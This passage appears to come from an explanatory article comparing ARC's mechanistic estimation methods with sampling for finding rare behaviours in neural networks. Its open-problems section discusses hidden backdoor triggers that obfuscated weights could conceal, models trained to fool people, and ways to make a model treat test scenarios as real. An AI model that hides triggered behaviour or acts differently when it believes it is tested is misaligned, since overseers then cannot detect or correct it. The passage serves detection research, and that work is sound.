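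These comparisons count arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), notes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice because nobody has optimised them for hardware. ARC also reports mechanistic methods for several other random problems, such as estimating the probability that a random point satisfies many random linear constraints, and partial progress on a two-layer network whose second layer is trained.

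### Open problems and objections

None of this yet covers a trained language model. The algorithm for random networks works because their activations stay close to a normal distribution, but terms the algorithm ignores can become important with training. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random. In small transformers, sampling methods still give the best results for rare outputs, as Hilton acknowledges.

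The principle itself is hard to test because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Hilton says that people at ARC can usually agree on whether an algorithm qualifies, but can't yet state a definition that others could check. He calls the principle a "bold conjecture". It is bold because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The "Mike's-Eye View", by an ARC researcher, says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

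Examining a network's weights may not be enough to find a hidden trigger. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, no practical analysis of the finished network would reveal the trigger. ARC proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. This wouldn't help someone who has only the finished weights, as is usual with a downloaded model.

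A mechanistic estimate also needs a description of the input distribution, but nobody has a formula for the prompts that people send to a chatbot. ARC plans to learn this distribution from samples and analyse only the model mechanistically. Its reasoning is that training may have optimised the model to fool people, while the data has not been optimised to do so. This distinction is reasonable, but part of the original problem remains. A sample of prompts provides little information about the rarest ones, so their estimated frequency would depend largely on the kind of distribution that the researcher assumed.

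One member of Hilton's audience asked how a researcher would find a distribution that contains the trigger. Hilton suggested randomising details that are hard to fake convincingly, such as the name of the president in 2032, so that the model would treat at least some of the documents as real. The researcher then needs a distribution with a small chance of triggering the behaviour instead of one input that certainly does. Another audience member objected that real failures may involve long interactions rather than a single input. Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover models that write text over many steps and run other programs, and that this sounds "scarily ambitious".

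### The case for sampling

Sampling doesn't require a theory of the model, so a researcher can use it on any network, including one whose weights are private or scrambled. Running the whole system lets the researcher include tools and long conversations. The average of a random sample is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated samples, and its standard error is easy to calculate. The 3/n limit holds whatever the network computes, but the guarantee for random MLPs is an average over random weights and doesn't limit the error for a particular network.

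An unbiased estimate is little help when the event is very rare, because the estimates can be correct on average without any single one being close. If the true rate is one in a million, a sample of 1,000 gives an estimate of zero about 999 times out of 1,000. In nearly all the remaining cases it gives 0.001, which is 1,000 times too high.

Researchers can also use knowledge of a model's structure to improve sampling. If they find that three neurons jointly control a dangerous output, they can use importance sampling to concentrate on inputs that activate all three. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method could do at least as well by using the same knowledge directly. But sampling has a practical advantage for finding circuits, because a successful search produces an input that triggers the behaviour. Researchers can then record the network's activations on that input, trace the components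 that contributed to the output, and test them by ablation.
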